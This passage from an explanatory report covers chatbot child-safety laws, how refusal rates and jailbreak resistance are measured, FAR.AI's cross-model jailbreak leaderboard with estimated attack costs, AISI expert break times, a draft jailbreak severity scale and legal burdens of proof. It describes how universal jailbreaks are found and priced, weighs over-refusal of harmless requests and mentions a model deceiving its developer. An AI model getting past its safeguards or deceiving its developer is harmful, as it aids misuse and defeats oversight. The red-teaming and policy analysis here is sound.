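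Conversations with companion chatbots also last much longer than a single test exchange. A chatbot that responds well to a first mention of self-harm may respond badly after weeks of intimate conversation, and a test made up of separate questions would not show this.

### The changes of 2026

California's SB 1119, known as Adam's Law, addresses that last problem. Newsom signed it on 10 September 2026. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), a chatbot's memory of earlier conversations must be off by default for children. For those aged 16 or over, an operator may turn it on by default only with effective controls, such as limits on long conversations, against the risk that memory will weaken the chatbot's safety measures.

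The new law keeps SB 243's protocol condition and, from July 2027, adds requirements to protect children. Before releasing a new or substantially modified companion chatbot, an operator must assess the risks to children and take reasonable measures to reduce them. It must have a crisis protocol that reduces any material risk of the chatbot promoting suicide or self-harm to a child. If it finds a credible and imminent threat, it must notify a parent whose account is linked to the child's, or give the child a direct way to reach a crisis line. It must also take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from encouraging disordered eating, simulating romantic interest in a child or claiming to be conscious.

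SB 1119 also deletes SB 243's duties towards users whom the operator knows to be minors, including the duty to take reasonable measures against sexually explicit images. Californian laws normally take effect on 1 January, and SB 1119 sets no later date for the deletion. On a plain reading, the old duties end six months before their replacements begin, although other laws on sexual material still apply.

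Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for each negligent violation and $15,000 for each intentional one. A negligent failure that affected 200 children could cost $1 million. Children who suffer actual harm can also sue, but a claim for emotional harm requires serious distress.

New York went further in October 2026 and banned certain "unsafe" chatbot behaviour with children, according to the Associated Press' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026). The protections begin in June 2027. A ban on behaviour is closer to a result condition than the 2025 law is, because an operator cannot comply just by producing a protocol.

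California is instead adding outside checks on whether its procedures work. Independent auditors will have to describe the tests an operator used to check whether its protections for children worked. The first audits are due by 1 January 2029, or before a chatbot's first public release if that is later. Operators with annual revenue below $500 million are exempt until 2032, which may leave out many of the smaller companies that specialise in companion chatbots.

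## How reliable are refusals, and how is that measured?

The best-protected AI models refuse nearly every plainly worded request for dangerous help, but skilled testers with enough time keep finding ways past the safeguards. The same model could block 99% of harmful requests in a company's test and still be jailbroken by experts in an afternoon. The percentage depends on which requests the testers sent, how skilled they were and how many tries they had.

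### What "99% blocked" leaves out

The choice of test requests alone can change the figure a great deal. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that the company's monitoring system caught 94.8% of the biology cases and 80.6% of the hacking cases in its tests. OpenAI had deliberately chosen hard cases, including borderline ones from real traffic, so these results are not directly comparable with the figure of over 99% for the classifier that restored Fable 5, which covers a single known technique. A regulator could not work out from any of these numbers what share of all dangerous requests gets an answer.

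The number of tries matters just as much. If a safeguard blocks each try with 99% probability and the tries are independent, the chance that at least one of 100 gets through is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. For 300 tries, it is about 95%.

Real attempts to get past refusals are not independent. Someone who keeps sending the same blocked request will mostly get the same refusal, so 100 repeats may be little more likely to succeed than one attempt. But an attacker who learns from each refusal becomes more likely to succeed with every attempt, unless the company notices the pattern and closes the account. Attackers can also share and reuse a prompt that works, so successes repeat too.

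Some harms also require many answers. OpenAI argues that serious hacking with a model takes dozens to hundreds of exchanges, and that an attacker who needs a new jailbreak for each one will spend far more and get worse results. If each step independently had a 50% chance of getting past the safeguards, the chance of completing 20 steps without a refusal would be less than one in a million.

A universal jailbreak removes this protection. OpenAI's automated search found one that barely affected the model's skill. With blocking switched off, the model solved 83.0% of the tasks in a hacking benchmark, compared with 83.6% without the jailbreak. With the safeguards on, the jailbreak initially succeeded on 10% of tasks, then on none after OpenAI strengthened them. This is good evidence that the strengthened safeguards stop that jailbreak, but weak evidence that they would stop a new one.

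### What a clean test establishes

If a model refuses all of n random attempts, testers can be 95% confident that its true failure rate is below roughly 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. It comes from setting (1 − p)^n, the chance of seeing no failures when the true failure rate is p, equal to 5% and solving for p. After 300 refusals in 300 attempts, testers can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1%. To support a claim of fewer than one failure in 10,000 at the same confidence level, they would need about 30,000 attempts without a failure.

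The bound applies only to the kind of attempt that the testers sampled, so thirty thousand refusals of existing jailbreaks provide little evidence that the model would refuse a new one.

### The price of strictness

Harmful requests are rare, so even an accurate filter mostly blocks harmless ones. If one request in 10,000 is harmful and the filter wrongly blocks 1% of the harmless ones, it blocks about 100 harmless requests for each harmful one. China's refusal test allows 5%, which would raise the ratio to about 500 to one.

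A developer can choose how suspicious a request must look before the classifier blocks it. Anthropic blocks requests to Fable 5 unless they look very clearly safe, and calls the probably harmless requests that this blocks the "safety margin". Suppose a classifier screens a million requests, 100 of them harmful. At one setting, it misses five of the harmful requests and blocks 0.5% of the harmless ones, or about 5,000. At a stricter setting, with a wider margin, it might miss only one but block 2% of the harmless requests, or about 20,000. The stricter setting would then stop four more harmful requests but also block about 15,000 more harmless ones. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what someone could do with those four answers. Anthropic thought Fable 5 was dangerous enough to need a wider margin than any of its earlier models.

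The margin also affects which failures matter. Anthropic sorts hacking-related requests into four categories:

- Prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware, which the classifiers should always block.
- High-risk dual uses, such as developing exploits, which security professionals also need. Anthropic blocks these until it has better ways of limiting access to people it can trust.
- Low-risk dual uses, such as finding flaws that other tools can already find. Anthropic expects to allow many of these but blocks a large fraction as part of the margin.
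- Benign uses, such as debugging, which the classifiers should allow.

A simple count of failures would give a jailbreak that unlocks only low-risk help the same weight as one that produces ransomware.

OpenAI's figures show the same trade-off in the other direction. In the company's biology tests, which measured the model's own refusals without the outer filters, GPT-5.6 Sol wrongly refused 1.1% of benign prompts, down from 8.3% for GPT-5.5. But it answered 5.7% of the most severe prompts unsafely, up from 4.2%. Either measure published alone could make the new model look simply better or worse.

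### FAR.AI's comparison of four models

Companies usually use their own tests to compare a model's safeguards with its predecessor's. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), for example, reports that its Astra model refused 91.5% of requests in the company's hacking jailbreak tests, against 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This result is evidence of progress, but nobody can compare it with a figure from Google or Anthropic.

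FAR.AI, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, tried to provide a common measure in July 2026. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek et al., 2026) tested leading models from four companies on 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber. The team combined 67 known techniques into 1,500 candidate jailbreaks, of which 1,000 were random combinations and 500 were chosen by an experienced red-teamer.

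The researchers first tested each candidate jailbreak on eight requests in a domain. If it worked on at least half, they tested it on 24 more, and if it again worked on at least half, they tested it on all 72. They called a jailbreak universal if it worked on at least three quarters of the requests in a domain.

| Model | Requests answered without a jailbreak (of 360) | Universal jailbreaks, random search (of 1,000) | Universal jailbreaks, expert choice (of 500) | Estimated cost of finding one by random search |
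|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Grok 4.5 | 15 | 63 | 385 | $58 |

Without a jailbreak, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol each answered one of the 360 requests, even though the researchers asked every question ten times. Under attack, their results differed widely. A regulator who tested only with plain questions, as China's refusal test may in practice do, would have rated them the same. MLCommons' *Announcing a New Standard for AI Security Measurement* describes a benchmark that addresses this by scoring each system twice on the same criteria, once normally and once under attack.

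The ranking is more dependable than the dollar amounts. For hacking requests to Grok 4.5, FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), gives a cost of $24, while an appendix to the full report gives $206 and $954. The $24 is what the researchers spent divided by the number of jailbreaks they found. The $206 is for an attacker who wants one jailbreak, screens candidates cheaply and then confirms that the best ones are reliable. It also accounts for many of the jailbreaks being near-duplicates, which makes the first one harder to find than the raw count suggests. The $954 is for an attacker who skips the screening. Varying these assumptions changed the costs a lot but never changed the order of the models.

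The $14,000 figure for the two strongest models is a lower bound on the average cost of finding a universal jailbreak. The researchers found none in 1,000 random combinations, so they used the rule of three and calculated the cost as if they had found about three. An attacker could still spend less by getting lucky or searching more cleverly. By the same rule, up to about 0.3% of all combinations might work. The researchers put the number of possible combinations at over 100 million, so some 300,000 working jailbreaks could remain undiscovered.

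The full results show no universal jailbreak of Grok 4.5 for biology, by either random search or expert choice, so FAR.AI's announcement also overstates the findings when it says that $58 was enough to develop an attack on Grok 4.5 that worked in every domain. Random search found no universal jailbreak for biology on any of the four models.

Timm and colleagues acknowledge several other limits:

- They tested only fixed attacks. They left out methods that keep adjusting a prompt in response to the model, which cost more but work better against strong safeguards.
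- They judged whether answers were specific and usable, but not whether they were accurate or would really help an attacker.
- Experts disagreed about some of the chemistry and explosives requests, which might have legitimate uses.
- The automated grader missed 23.6% of the successful jailbreak attempts that human reviewers identified.

The last of these probably makes the weaker models look better than they are. If the grader's misses were evenly spread, a jailbreak would have to succeed about 98% of the time for the grader to record a 75% success rate. The two weaker models may therefore have more universal jailbreaks than the table shows. The grader is less likely to have missed successes against the stronger models, since reviewers checked 100 attempts on each of two earlier models, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, and confirmed no successes.

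### A possible legal floor

FAR.AI based a proposed Minimal Standard for Safeguards, version 1.0, on its test. To meet the standard, a developer must use reasonable, state-of-the-art safeguards, so that no known or easily discovered jailbreak of the tested kinds reliably produces usable help with mass-casualty weapons or cyberattacks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* suggests that governments could require the AI systems they buy to meet the standard, and could use the test results to decide which models to test more closely.

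The standard has an advantage as a legal minimum. It requires only defences that other companies have described publicly and already use, so a company that fails can't easily argue that compliance is impossible. This would suit rules such as the EU's ban on image generators with inadequate safeguards, which already refers to the state of the art. However, FAR.AI did not test images of that kind.

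FAR.AI's standard would work badly as the only legal requirement. FAR.AI says that passing is "not a certificate of safety". A jailbreak that works on 70% of requests would not count as universal in its test, though it would be very useful to most attackers. Developers could also train their filters on the listed techniques and remain vulnerable to others. FAR.AI plans to keep revising the standard for this reason, so legislators would have to decide whether to adopt one fixed version or let a private organisation change what the law requires.

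The test also covered only models that run on their developers' servers, and developers of open-weight models could not rely on many of the defences that FAR.AI recommends.

### How long experts need

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures safeguards by how long its specialists take to defeat them. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, says AISI had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested.

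The safeguards of some systems had become much harder to break. AISI compared two leading models, released six months apart, on requests for help with biological misuse. An expert broke the earlier model's safeguards in 10 minutes with a publicly known method. Breaking the later model's safeguards required a new method and more than seven hours, about 40 times as much effort.

Progress was uneven, however. Some recent systems could still be broken with simple, widely available jailbreaks, and safeguards were usually weaker outside biology. The institute found that a model's general ability explained only about 10% of the variation in resistance to attack. It concluded that robustness depends mainly on how much work the developer puts into defences.

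FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, but The Decoder reports that in 2026 AISI took six hours to develop one that worked on every malicious hacking request OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but a configuration problem kept AISI from checking the final version.

AISI found universal jailbreaks for hacking in every round of testing GPT-5.6, often within hours. Its testers had help that ordinary attackers lack, including the exact wording of OpenAI's policies and live feedback on what the classifiers had flagged. OpenAI worked to block the reported jailbreaks before it launched the model on 9 July, and FAR.AI tested it a few days later. The two sets of results are therefore consistent. FAR.AI showed that GPT-5.6 Sol resists a large number of ready-made attacks, while AISI showed that well-informed specialists could develop new ones that worked and expected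 them to keep doing so.

Attackers may not always need that much human effort. In February 2026 AISI announced an automated way to generate universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. FAR.AI's test excluded this type of attack.

OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra, which followed in September, is significantly more robust than GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI does not appear to have published a comparable expert time for Astra. Such times are hard to compare anyway unless the testers had similar skills and the same access.

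### Rating the damage

Since testers will go on finding jailbreaks, developers and governments need a way to tell serious ones from trivial ones. In July 2026 Anthropic published an early draft of a Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which it is developing with other companies. It scores each jailbreak on four axes:

- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools they already have. The top score is for help that would significantly speed up even an expert.
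- Breadth is how many different targets or kinds of attack the same technique works on.
- Ease of weaponisation is how little effort and skill an attacker needs to turn the technique into a working attack.
- Discoverability is how easily an attacker can find or obtain the technique.

The assessor adds up the scores to get a provisional level, from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. If the capability gain is zero, the assessor stops and rates the jailbreak CJS-0, however broad or well known it is.

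Assessors may raise the provisional level but not lower it. They might raise it if a narrow jailbreak has revealed a critical flaw in widely used software, if the developer has no quick fix, or if the jailbreak becomes more dangerous in combination with others. The rule prevents a company from lowering an embarrassing score after calculating it, though the company can still score the four axes leniently.

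Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a flaw in common logging software that became public in December 2021. If a jailbroken model had found it that month, before any other tool could, the capability gain would have been high. Doing the same thing today would give zero gain and drop the level to CJS-0, because every security scanner already detects the flaw. Each assessment starts from the tools available at the time, so this drop does not break the rule against lowering a level.

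By that reasoning, the jailbreak in Amazon's June report would probably rate CJS-0, since Anthropic found that other public models could do everything in it. The scale therefore relies on the argument Anthropic made against the export order, and a government that worries about any leak from a very capable model may not accept it. The draft also leaves unclear whether the tools attackers already have include the abilities of a rival's equally dangerous model that anyone can jailbreak for $58. If they do, one company's weak safeguards would make failures at every other company look less serious.

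Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* compares the idea of scoring jailbreak severity to the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which security teams use to decide which software flaws to fix first. It argues that a security problem nobody will fully solve needs a standard way of describing severity. Agreeing on the axes would not settle who does the scoring. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, by Adam Gleave and co-authors, complains that AI companies listen to outside researchers but dispute how severe their findings are, decide alone how quickly to update safeguards, and don't guarantee to act at all. Gleave leads FAR.AI, which tests models for many of these companies.

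In September OpenAI said it was working with industry partners on a common rating system for jailbreaks. No finished version appears to have followed, and Anthropic's draft covers only hacking, so developers still have no shared scale for rating a jailbreak that gets a model to help with a biological weapon.

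## Who has to prove that the safeguards work?

It depends on the law. A company usually has to prove that its safeguards work when it applies for a licence, handles personal data or claims fair use. An authority that enforces a ban, or a person who sues for damages, usually has to prove that the safeguards don't work.

People often confuse three questions: who must bring evidence, who loses if the evidence is unclear, and how strong the evidence must be. Suppose a judge has heard all the evidence about a filter and thinks it equally likely to have been adequate or inadequate. The company loses if it had to prove the filter was adequate, but wins if the claimant had to prove it was inadequate. The required strength matters when the judge leans one way. A judge who thinks the party with the burden of proof is 60% likely to be right will side with that party if the test is "more likely than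 not", but not if the law requires a high degree of probability, as it does in many European courts.

The side without the burden of proof may still need evidence. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, Meta had to prove fair use, but it won because the authors suing it offered no evidence that its models would flood the market with competing books.

### The regimes compared

| Situation | Who must prove what | How strong the proof must be |
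|---|---|---|
| US export licence | The applicant must persuade the agency to allow the export | No published measure for AI safeguards |
| Personal data under the GDPR | The company must prove that its protective measures were appropriate | Set by national law |
| EU ban on image generators with weak safeguards | The authority must show that each element of the ban is met | Enough to survive review by a court |
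| Fair use in US copyright law | The defendant must establish the defence | More likely than not |
| Negligence in US law | The claimant must prove a lack of reasonable care that caused harm | More likely than not |
| Defective products in EU law | The claimant must prove a defect, damage and a causal link | Set by national law, but lower in complex cases |

A licence applicant doesn't yet have permission, so any doubt keeps its model off the market. Under the military-intelligence rule in the June 2026 letter, the Commerce Department even starts from a presumption of denial.

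Under a ban, doubt favours the provider. An authority enforcing the EU's rule on sexual images must show that the images are a foreseeable and reproducible outcome and that the safeguards are inadequate. The provider should still expect to produce test results, because the preamble calls for measures that "demonstrably" work. Under *Article 101* of the EU's AI Act, the Commission can fine a provider of a general-purpose model only for an intentional or negligent breach. The Commission must first send the provider its preliminary findings, and a 2026 EU regulation on these proceedings allows the provider to respond with its own evidence.

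A defendant who claims fair use has to prove only what the other side disputes, so Anthropic never had to show in *Bartz v. Anthropic* how often its filter worked.

In a negligence case, a successful jailbreak doesn't prove that the developer was careless, because attackers can also get past a careful developer's safeguards. The claimant has to find out what the developer tested, which warnings it had received and how quickly it reacted, and nearly all of that information is in the developer's files.

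### Article 5(2) of the GDPR

Article 5(2) of the GDPR makes a company responsible for following the regulation's principles and requires it to be able to demonstrate that it does. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Natsionalna agentsia za prihodite* (2023) settled how this applies in lawsuits. Hackers had broken into the systems of Bulgaria's tax agency, and personal data appeared online. The breach affected more than six million people, one of whom claimed about €510 for her fear that someone would misuse her data. A court in Sofia dismissed the claim, partly because she had not proved that the agency had failed to take security measures.

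The EU's judges required the agency to prove that its security was appropriate. They reasoned that this encourages organisations to do everything they can to prevent breaches. If victims had to prove the opposite, their right to compensation would lose much of its effect.

But the judges also held that a successful hack does not by itself prove that the security was inadequate, because the GDPR requires organisations to reduce risks, not eliminate them. A national court must examine the measures themselves, how the organisation applied them and what they achieved in practice. It can't treat a favourable expert report as automatically decisive, and it may not need a report if an independent authority has recently reviewed the measures.

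That case concerned a database, not a chatbot, but the judges described the burden of proof as a general rule. A company whose model leaks personal data, such as someone's medical history, would therefore probably have to prove that its filters were appropriate. It could win even after a jailbreak if it had good records.

### The new Product Liability Directive

The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) makes manufacturers pay for the damage their defective products cause, even if they weren't careless. Software counts as a product even if customers only use it over the internet, and the provider of an AI system counts as a manufacturer. The directive doesn't cover free and open-source software that nobody develops or supplies commercially.

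The new rules cover products placed on the market from 9 December 2026. The original wording would have excluded products launched on that day, but the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) corrected this in May. Older products, including Fable 5 as released in June, stay under the previous directive, though a substantial modification can make one count as new.

Member states must write the directive into national law by 9 December, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*. Austria looks likely to be late. Januschewsky (2026) reports in *Neue Produkthaftung* that the Austrian government had not yet sent a bill to parliament five days before the deadline.

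Only people, not companies, can claim under the directive. They can claim for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property they don't use exclusively for work, and loss of data they don't use professionally. A privacy violation or a purely financial loss is not enough on its own. The directive therefore offers little help to a publisher whose lyrics leak or to someone whose address a chatbot reveals.

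The claimant must prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused the damage. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public has a right to expect or that the law requires. Outsiders would struggle to prove that an AI model is defective, so the directive helps them get evidence. Once a claimant has shown that the claim is plausible, the court must order the company to disclose the relevant evidence it holds, within limits that protect trade secrets. The company may also have to compile new documents from its records.

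The court presumes that the product was defective in any of three situations:

- The company fails to disclose the evidence.
- The claimant shows that the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm.
- The claimant shows that an obvious malfunction caused the damage during foreseeable use or in ordinary circumstances.

If the claimant has established a defect, the court also presumes that it caused the damage, as long as the damage is typical of such a defect. If technical complexity makes full proof excessively difficult even after disclosure, the claimant only has to show that the defect or the causal link is likely. One example in the preamble is a claimant who would otherwise have to explain the inner workings of an AI system. The company can rebut all of these presumptions.

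EU judges had already made it easier for claimants to prove a defect before the directive. Mondaq's *Defective by design* describes a 2015 ruling on pacemakers and implanted defibrillators from a group with an unusually high failure rate. The Court of Justice held that such devices could count as defective without proof that the one in a particular patient was faulty. The same reasoning suits a chatbot that runs on its developer's servers, because all its customers use the same model, with the same weaknesses.

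### A jailbreak and a wiped laptop

Suppose a company launches a chatbot in the EU in January 2027. In March, a criminal uses a jailbreak to make it write malware, which destroys the only copies of a woman's family photographs. The police find the conversation on the criminal's computer.

The woman can claim for the loss of private data, and the conversation should make her claim plausible enough for the court to order disclosure. She could ask for the company's red-teaming results and any earlier reports of the same jailbreak. If the company withholds these documents, the court presumes a defect. She would have little need for that presumption if the documents showed that the company had known about the technique for weeks and done nothing.

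The claimant's case is harder if the documents show that the company was diligent and the jailbreak technique was new. The company can argue that the public has no right to expect a chatbot whose safeguards nobody can bypass. It can't rely on having warned everyone that jailbreaks happen, because under the preamble a warning does not make an otherwise defective product safe. But the claimant probably can't invoke an obvious malfunction, since the preamble ties foreseeable use to lawful behaviour. She would have to show that a defect is likely and that proving more would be excessively difficult.

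The company might also argue that nobody could have discovered the defect. This defence depends on the most advanced knowledge available anywhere, not on what the company knew, so it is unlikely to cover a jailbreak that one criminal found in an evening. The company also cannot avoid liability by showing that the weakness appeared only after the launch, because it can update the chatbot at any time.

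Causation may be the woman's biggest problem. The company could try to show that other tools would have written the same malware, an argument like the one Anthropic made in June. But if a defect helped to cause the damage, the part played by a third party, here the criminal, does not reduce the manufacturer's liability.

The directive also might not apply, because its preamble excludes information, such as e-books and "mere source code", from the definition of a product. The company could argue that its chatbot supplied only information. The woman would reply that the defective product is the chatbot itself, which is software. Her argument seems stronger, but no court has yet had to decide the question.

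A claimant has three years to sue from the time she knows about the damage, the defect and who is responsible. A company that keeps conversations for only 30 days, as Anthropic does with its strongest models, may no longer have its own copy of the relevant conversation when she sues.

The directive's presumptions do not apply to claims outside it, such as those for privacy violations. The Commission proposed separate AI liability rules in 2022 but withdrew them in 2025. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for a new liability law in October 2026, and that the centre-right replied that the AI Act is enough.

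### Proving that no bypass exists

A developer can show how hard it tried to break its own model and what its tests found, but it can't prove that no bypass exists, because users can word requests in endless ways and tests cover only a few of them. A challenger needs only one working bypass to prove that the safeguards can fail. If the legal standard is whether anyone can get past the safeguards, a patient enough challenger will always win.

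Legislators can avoid this by asking the company to prove something else. Under the GDPR, for example, the company must prove that its measures were appropriate, which it can do with documents and tests. Developers have also begun to write safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough in a particular setting. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) sketches one that tries to show that a model with safeguards does not raise the risk of a large-scale harm above a set threshold. The developer breaks this claim into smaller ones that it can test. The sketch allows for new jailbreaks by assuming that the developer can notice a growing risk and fix it within a month, before it crosses the threshold. The month is a placeholder that each developer would replace with its own cautious estimate.

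According to Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a developer can argue either that its model is not capable enough to cause severe harm or that its safeguards keep the risk of misuse tolerably low. The first argument still holds if someone jailbreaks the model, because bypassing a weak model's safeguards gains them little. Anthropic could not make that argument for Fable 5 because it had described the underlying model as dangerous.

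A challenger's single example of a bypass proves only that the safeguards are imperfect, which hardly any developer denies. Somebody still has to prove how much the bypass unlocks and how easily other people can repeat it.

### The June letter

The export order against Fable 5 stated no standard of proof and did not specify how reliable the safeguards had to become. Rozenshtein called it a "standardless export letter" based on contested facts. The letter gave no specific reasons, and Anthropic had to work out which report lay behind it. Any doubt still counted against Anthropic, because its models stayed offline until officials were satisfied. Hengesbaugh observed in *Thought for the week* that it was difficult to know from the outside how serious the exploit was.

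In its statement on the order, Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but said it should do so through a transparent statutory process based on technical facts. The company also warned that recalling every model with a narrow jailbreak would "essentially halt all new model deployments".

An EU authority would have had to explain more, because *Regulation (EU) 2019/1020* requires national authorities that restrict a product to state the exact grounds. US officials might answer that they cannot publish intelligence about foreign hackers. The EU's Court of Justice faced a similar problem in 2013 in the case of Yassin Kadi, whose assets the EU had frozen because his name was on a United Nations terrorism list (judgment reproduced on BAILII).

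In a ruling on EU sanctions, the judges held that the authority must give specific and concrete reasons for sanctioning a person. If the person disputes those reasons, the authority must show that they are well founded, and the person doesn't have to prove that they are unfounded. The authority may have good grounds for keeping evidence from the person, but it can't use secrecy to keep that evidence from the judges. If it refuses to produce evidence and the remaining material doesn't support a reason, the judges disregard that reason. The ruling doesn't bind the United States, but a similar procedure could work for an AI model. Officials could show a judge the jailbreak in private and give the company at least a summary.

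### Should the burden fall on the developer or the state?

One reason to put the burden of proof on the developer is that it holds much of the evidence, including the test results, the logs and the classifier. It can also fix weaknesses that outsiders can only report, and having to prove that its safeguards work gives it a reason to test them properly. But a court can order disclosure without shifting the burden. The Product Liability Directive allows this, and its preamble states the aim of avoiding "a reversal of the burden of proof". Developers also lack some of the evidence, and a government may know much more than they do about who is trying to misuse a model.

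The argument for putting the burden of proof on the government starts with the harm a wrongful ban would do. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, argues that unpredictable shutdowns push customers towards Chinese models. He would keep the burden on the government throughout. A restriction would lapse unless officials obtained an independently validated finding and explained it in writing by a deadline. The explanation is also useful because a company can't fix or rebut a problem that nobody has described to it.

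However, wrongly permitting a deployment can be much worse than wrongly banning one, because a company can recover from losing three weeks of sales but nobody can undo the release of a pathogen. Collecting proof also takes time, during which the model stays available.

How strong the evidence for a ban should be depends on the harm each possible mistake would do. Let *p* be the probability that the safeguards are inadequate, *H* the harm of leaving an inadequately protected model on the market, and *B* the harm of banning an adequately protected one. A ban does less expected harm than inaction if *pH* is greater than (1 − *p*)*B*, which means *p* is greater than *B*/(*B* + *H*). If the two mistakes are equally bad, the authority should ban the model only when *p* is above 50%. If wrongly leaving the model available is nine times as bad as wrongly banning it, the authority should ban it when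 *p* is above 10%. It would therefore make little sense to apply the same standard of proof to safeguards on song lyrics and safeguards on biological weapons.

A short suspension is easier to justify than a long one because it does less harm and gives officials time to find better evidence. Rasser proposes a 72-hour emergency review, followed by a temporary order, independent validation and a written decision within 30 days. He answers the objection that nobody can test a leading model in three days by saying that reviewers would only be checking one reported exploit against results they already have. Under this sensible compromise, unresolved doubt would count against the developer for a few weeks and against the government after that.

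### Who can supply credible evidence?

A reported bypass is fairly easy to verify, whoever found it, because others can run the same prompt. When testers report no bypass, the strength of that evidence depends on how hard they looked, which readers usually can't see. Conflicts of interest therefore matter most when testers find nothing, or when they judge how serious a finding is.

Government testers can use classified information and don't depend on clients for income. But CAISI, the US testing body, is part of the Commerce Department, which issued the June order, and the Commerce Secretary can dismiss its leaders at will. Rasser reports that it has about 30 staff and roughly a tenth of its British counterpart's funding. It has completed more than 40 evaluations, and five leading companies have agreed to let it test models before release. If that access depends on the companies' goodwill,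 its testers may hesitate to upset them.

Independent auditors can see internal records that other outsiders can't. But even where an auditor's fee isn't allowed to depend on the result, as in Illinois, an auditor hired by the developer will want next year's contract, and a harsh report puts that contract at risk.

Rivals have the skill to break a model and a strong motive to try, but they may also gain if it leaves the market. Amazon's interests in June were more complicated because, although Rasser calls it a competitor of Anthropic, it is also an investor and, as Rozenshtein points out, supplies the company's computing power. Others could check whether the technique worked, whatever Amazon's motives. Those motives matter more when judging Amazon's account of the danger, which reached a cabinet secretary before any independent tester had publicly assessed it.

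Testers paid by the developer often get better access than outsiders, but the developer may choose what they test and whether to publish the results. Freelance researchers who earn a reward for each flaw have an incentive to make every flaw sound serious.

Rasser would accredit several competing evaluators, fund the reviewing agency from public money instead of industry fees, and make officials wait before they take jobs in the industry. A regulator could also choose the auditor and bill the developer, so that a lenient report would not help the auditor win more work. Using several kinds of tester also helps. If a government laboratory, a hired firm and a rival developer all fail to break a model, their conflicts of interest are unlikely to explain the result, because the rival had an incentive to succeed.

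## What follows in law when a jailbreak succeeds?

Under most of the rules described so far, a successful jailbreak has legal consequences for the developer only if it caused harm or showed that the safeguards were weaker than the law requires. The main exceptions are US export control and court orders like the Dutch one against Grok, under which a single forbidden answer can be a violation.

### From repair to damages

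| Consequence | Where it can arise | Trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Repair without penalty | The song lyrics agreement; the EU image ban, if the safeguards were adequate | A report that forbidden output is getting through |
| Notice to an authority | California; New York from 2027; the EU code of practice; the GDPR | Usually serious harm; under the GDPR, a personal data breach |
| Restricted access | US export control; court orders | A danger that officials or a judge connect with certain users |
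| Withdrawal | US export control; the EU AI Act; the GDPR | Officials find the risk unacceptable or the processing unlawful |
| Fine or civil penalty | The EU AI Act; the GDPR; state AI laws; export control; the Dutch order | Breach of a duty, or one forbidden output under the strictest rules |
| Damages | Copyright; product liability; negligence; California's chatbot law | Harm or infringement for which the company is liable |

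This ranking reflects legal seriousness more than cost. Eighteen days without Fable 5 probably cost Anthropic more than the $1 million that California can seek for a violation of SB 53.

A restriction can apply to a single account. In April 2026, a California judge ordered OpenAI to keep a man locked out of ChatGPT until a hearing in May, according to Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026). His ex-girlfriend had accused him of using ChatGPT to harass her. OpenAI had already suspended the account, so the order mainly prevented the company from restoring his access.

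### Which jailbreaks must a company report?

California's SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours. From 1 January 2027, New York's deadline is 72 hours.

Companies that sign the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice promise an initial report to the AI Office within a period that depends on the harm:

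- Two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure.
- Five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model's weights.
- Ten days for a death.
- Fifteen days for serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights.

They must then send updates at least every four weeks, and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

A jailbreak that harmed nobody generally falls outside all these duties. California's definition covers actual harm from a catastrophic risk, and deaths or injuries that result from tampering with a model's weights or losing control of it. Only one category requires no injury, and it covers a model that deceives its own developer. New York's final act follows this definition closely. An earlier version, which New York dropped, also counted a "critical failure" of technical controls if the failure clearly increased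 the risk of critical harm. Under that version, a universal jailbreak for biological weapons might have qualified before anyone used it.

The EU code partly fills this gap. After a near miss, a company may have to update the report in which it justified releasing the model and send the new version to the AI Office. The GDPR separately sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting personal data breaches, except those unlikely to put anyone at risk. That duty might apply if a jailbreak extracts someone's medical history, though it is unclear whether a model's answer counts as a breach of security.

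None of the AI incident rules would clearly have required a report of the Amazon jailbreak in June, which caused no publicly known harm. Anthropic has since promised to notify the US government of significant jailbreaks, but not all other developers have made the same public promise. A legal duty to report jailbreaks would need a severity threshold, because officials would otherwise receive too many reports of trivial cases.

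### Did The New York Times "hack" ChatGPT?

Developers often answer a claim by blaming the user who got past the safeguards. OpenAI used this argument against The New York Times, which sued it and Microsoft for copyright infringement in December 2023. The newspaper's complaint included 100 examples of GPT-4 reproducing several paragraphs of its articles.

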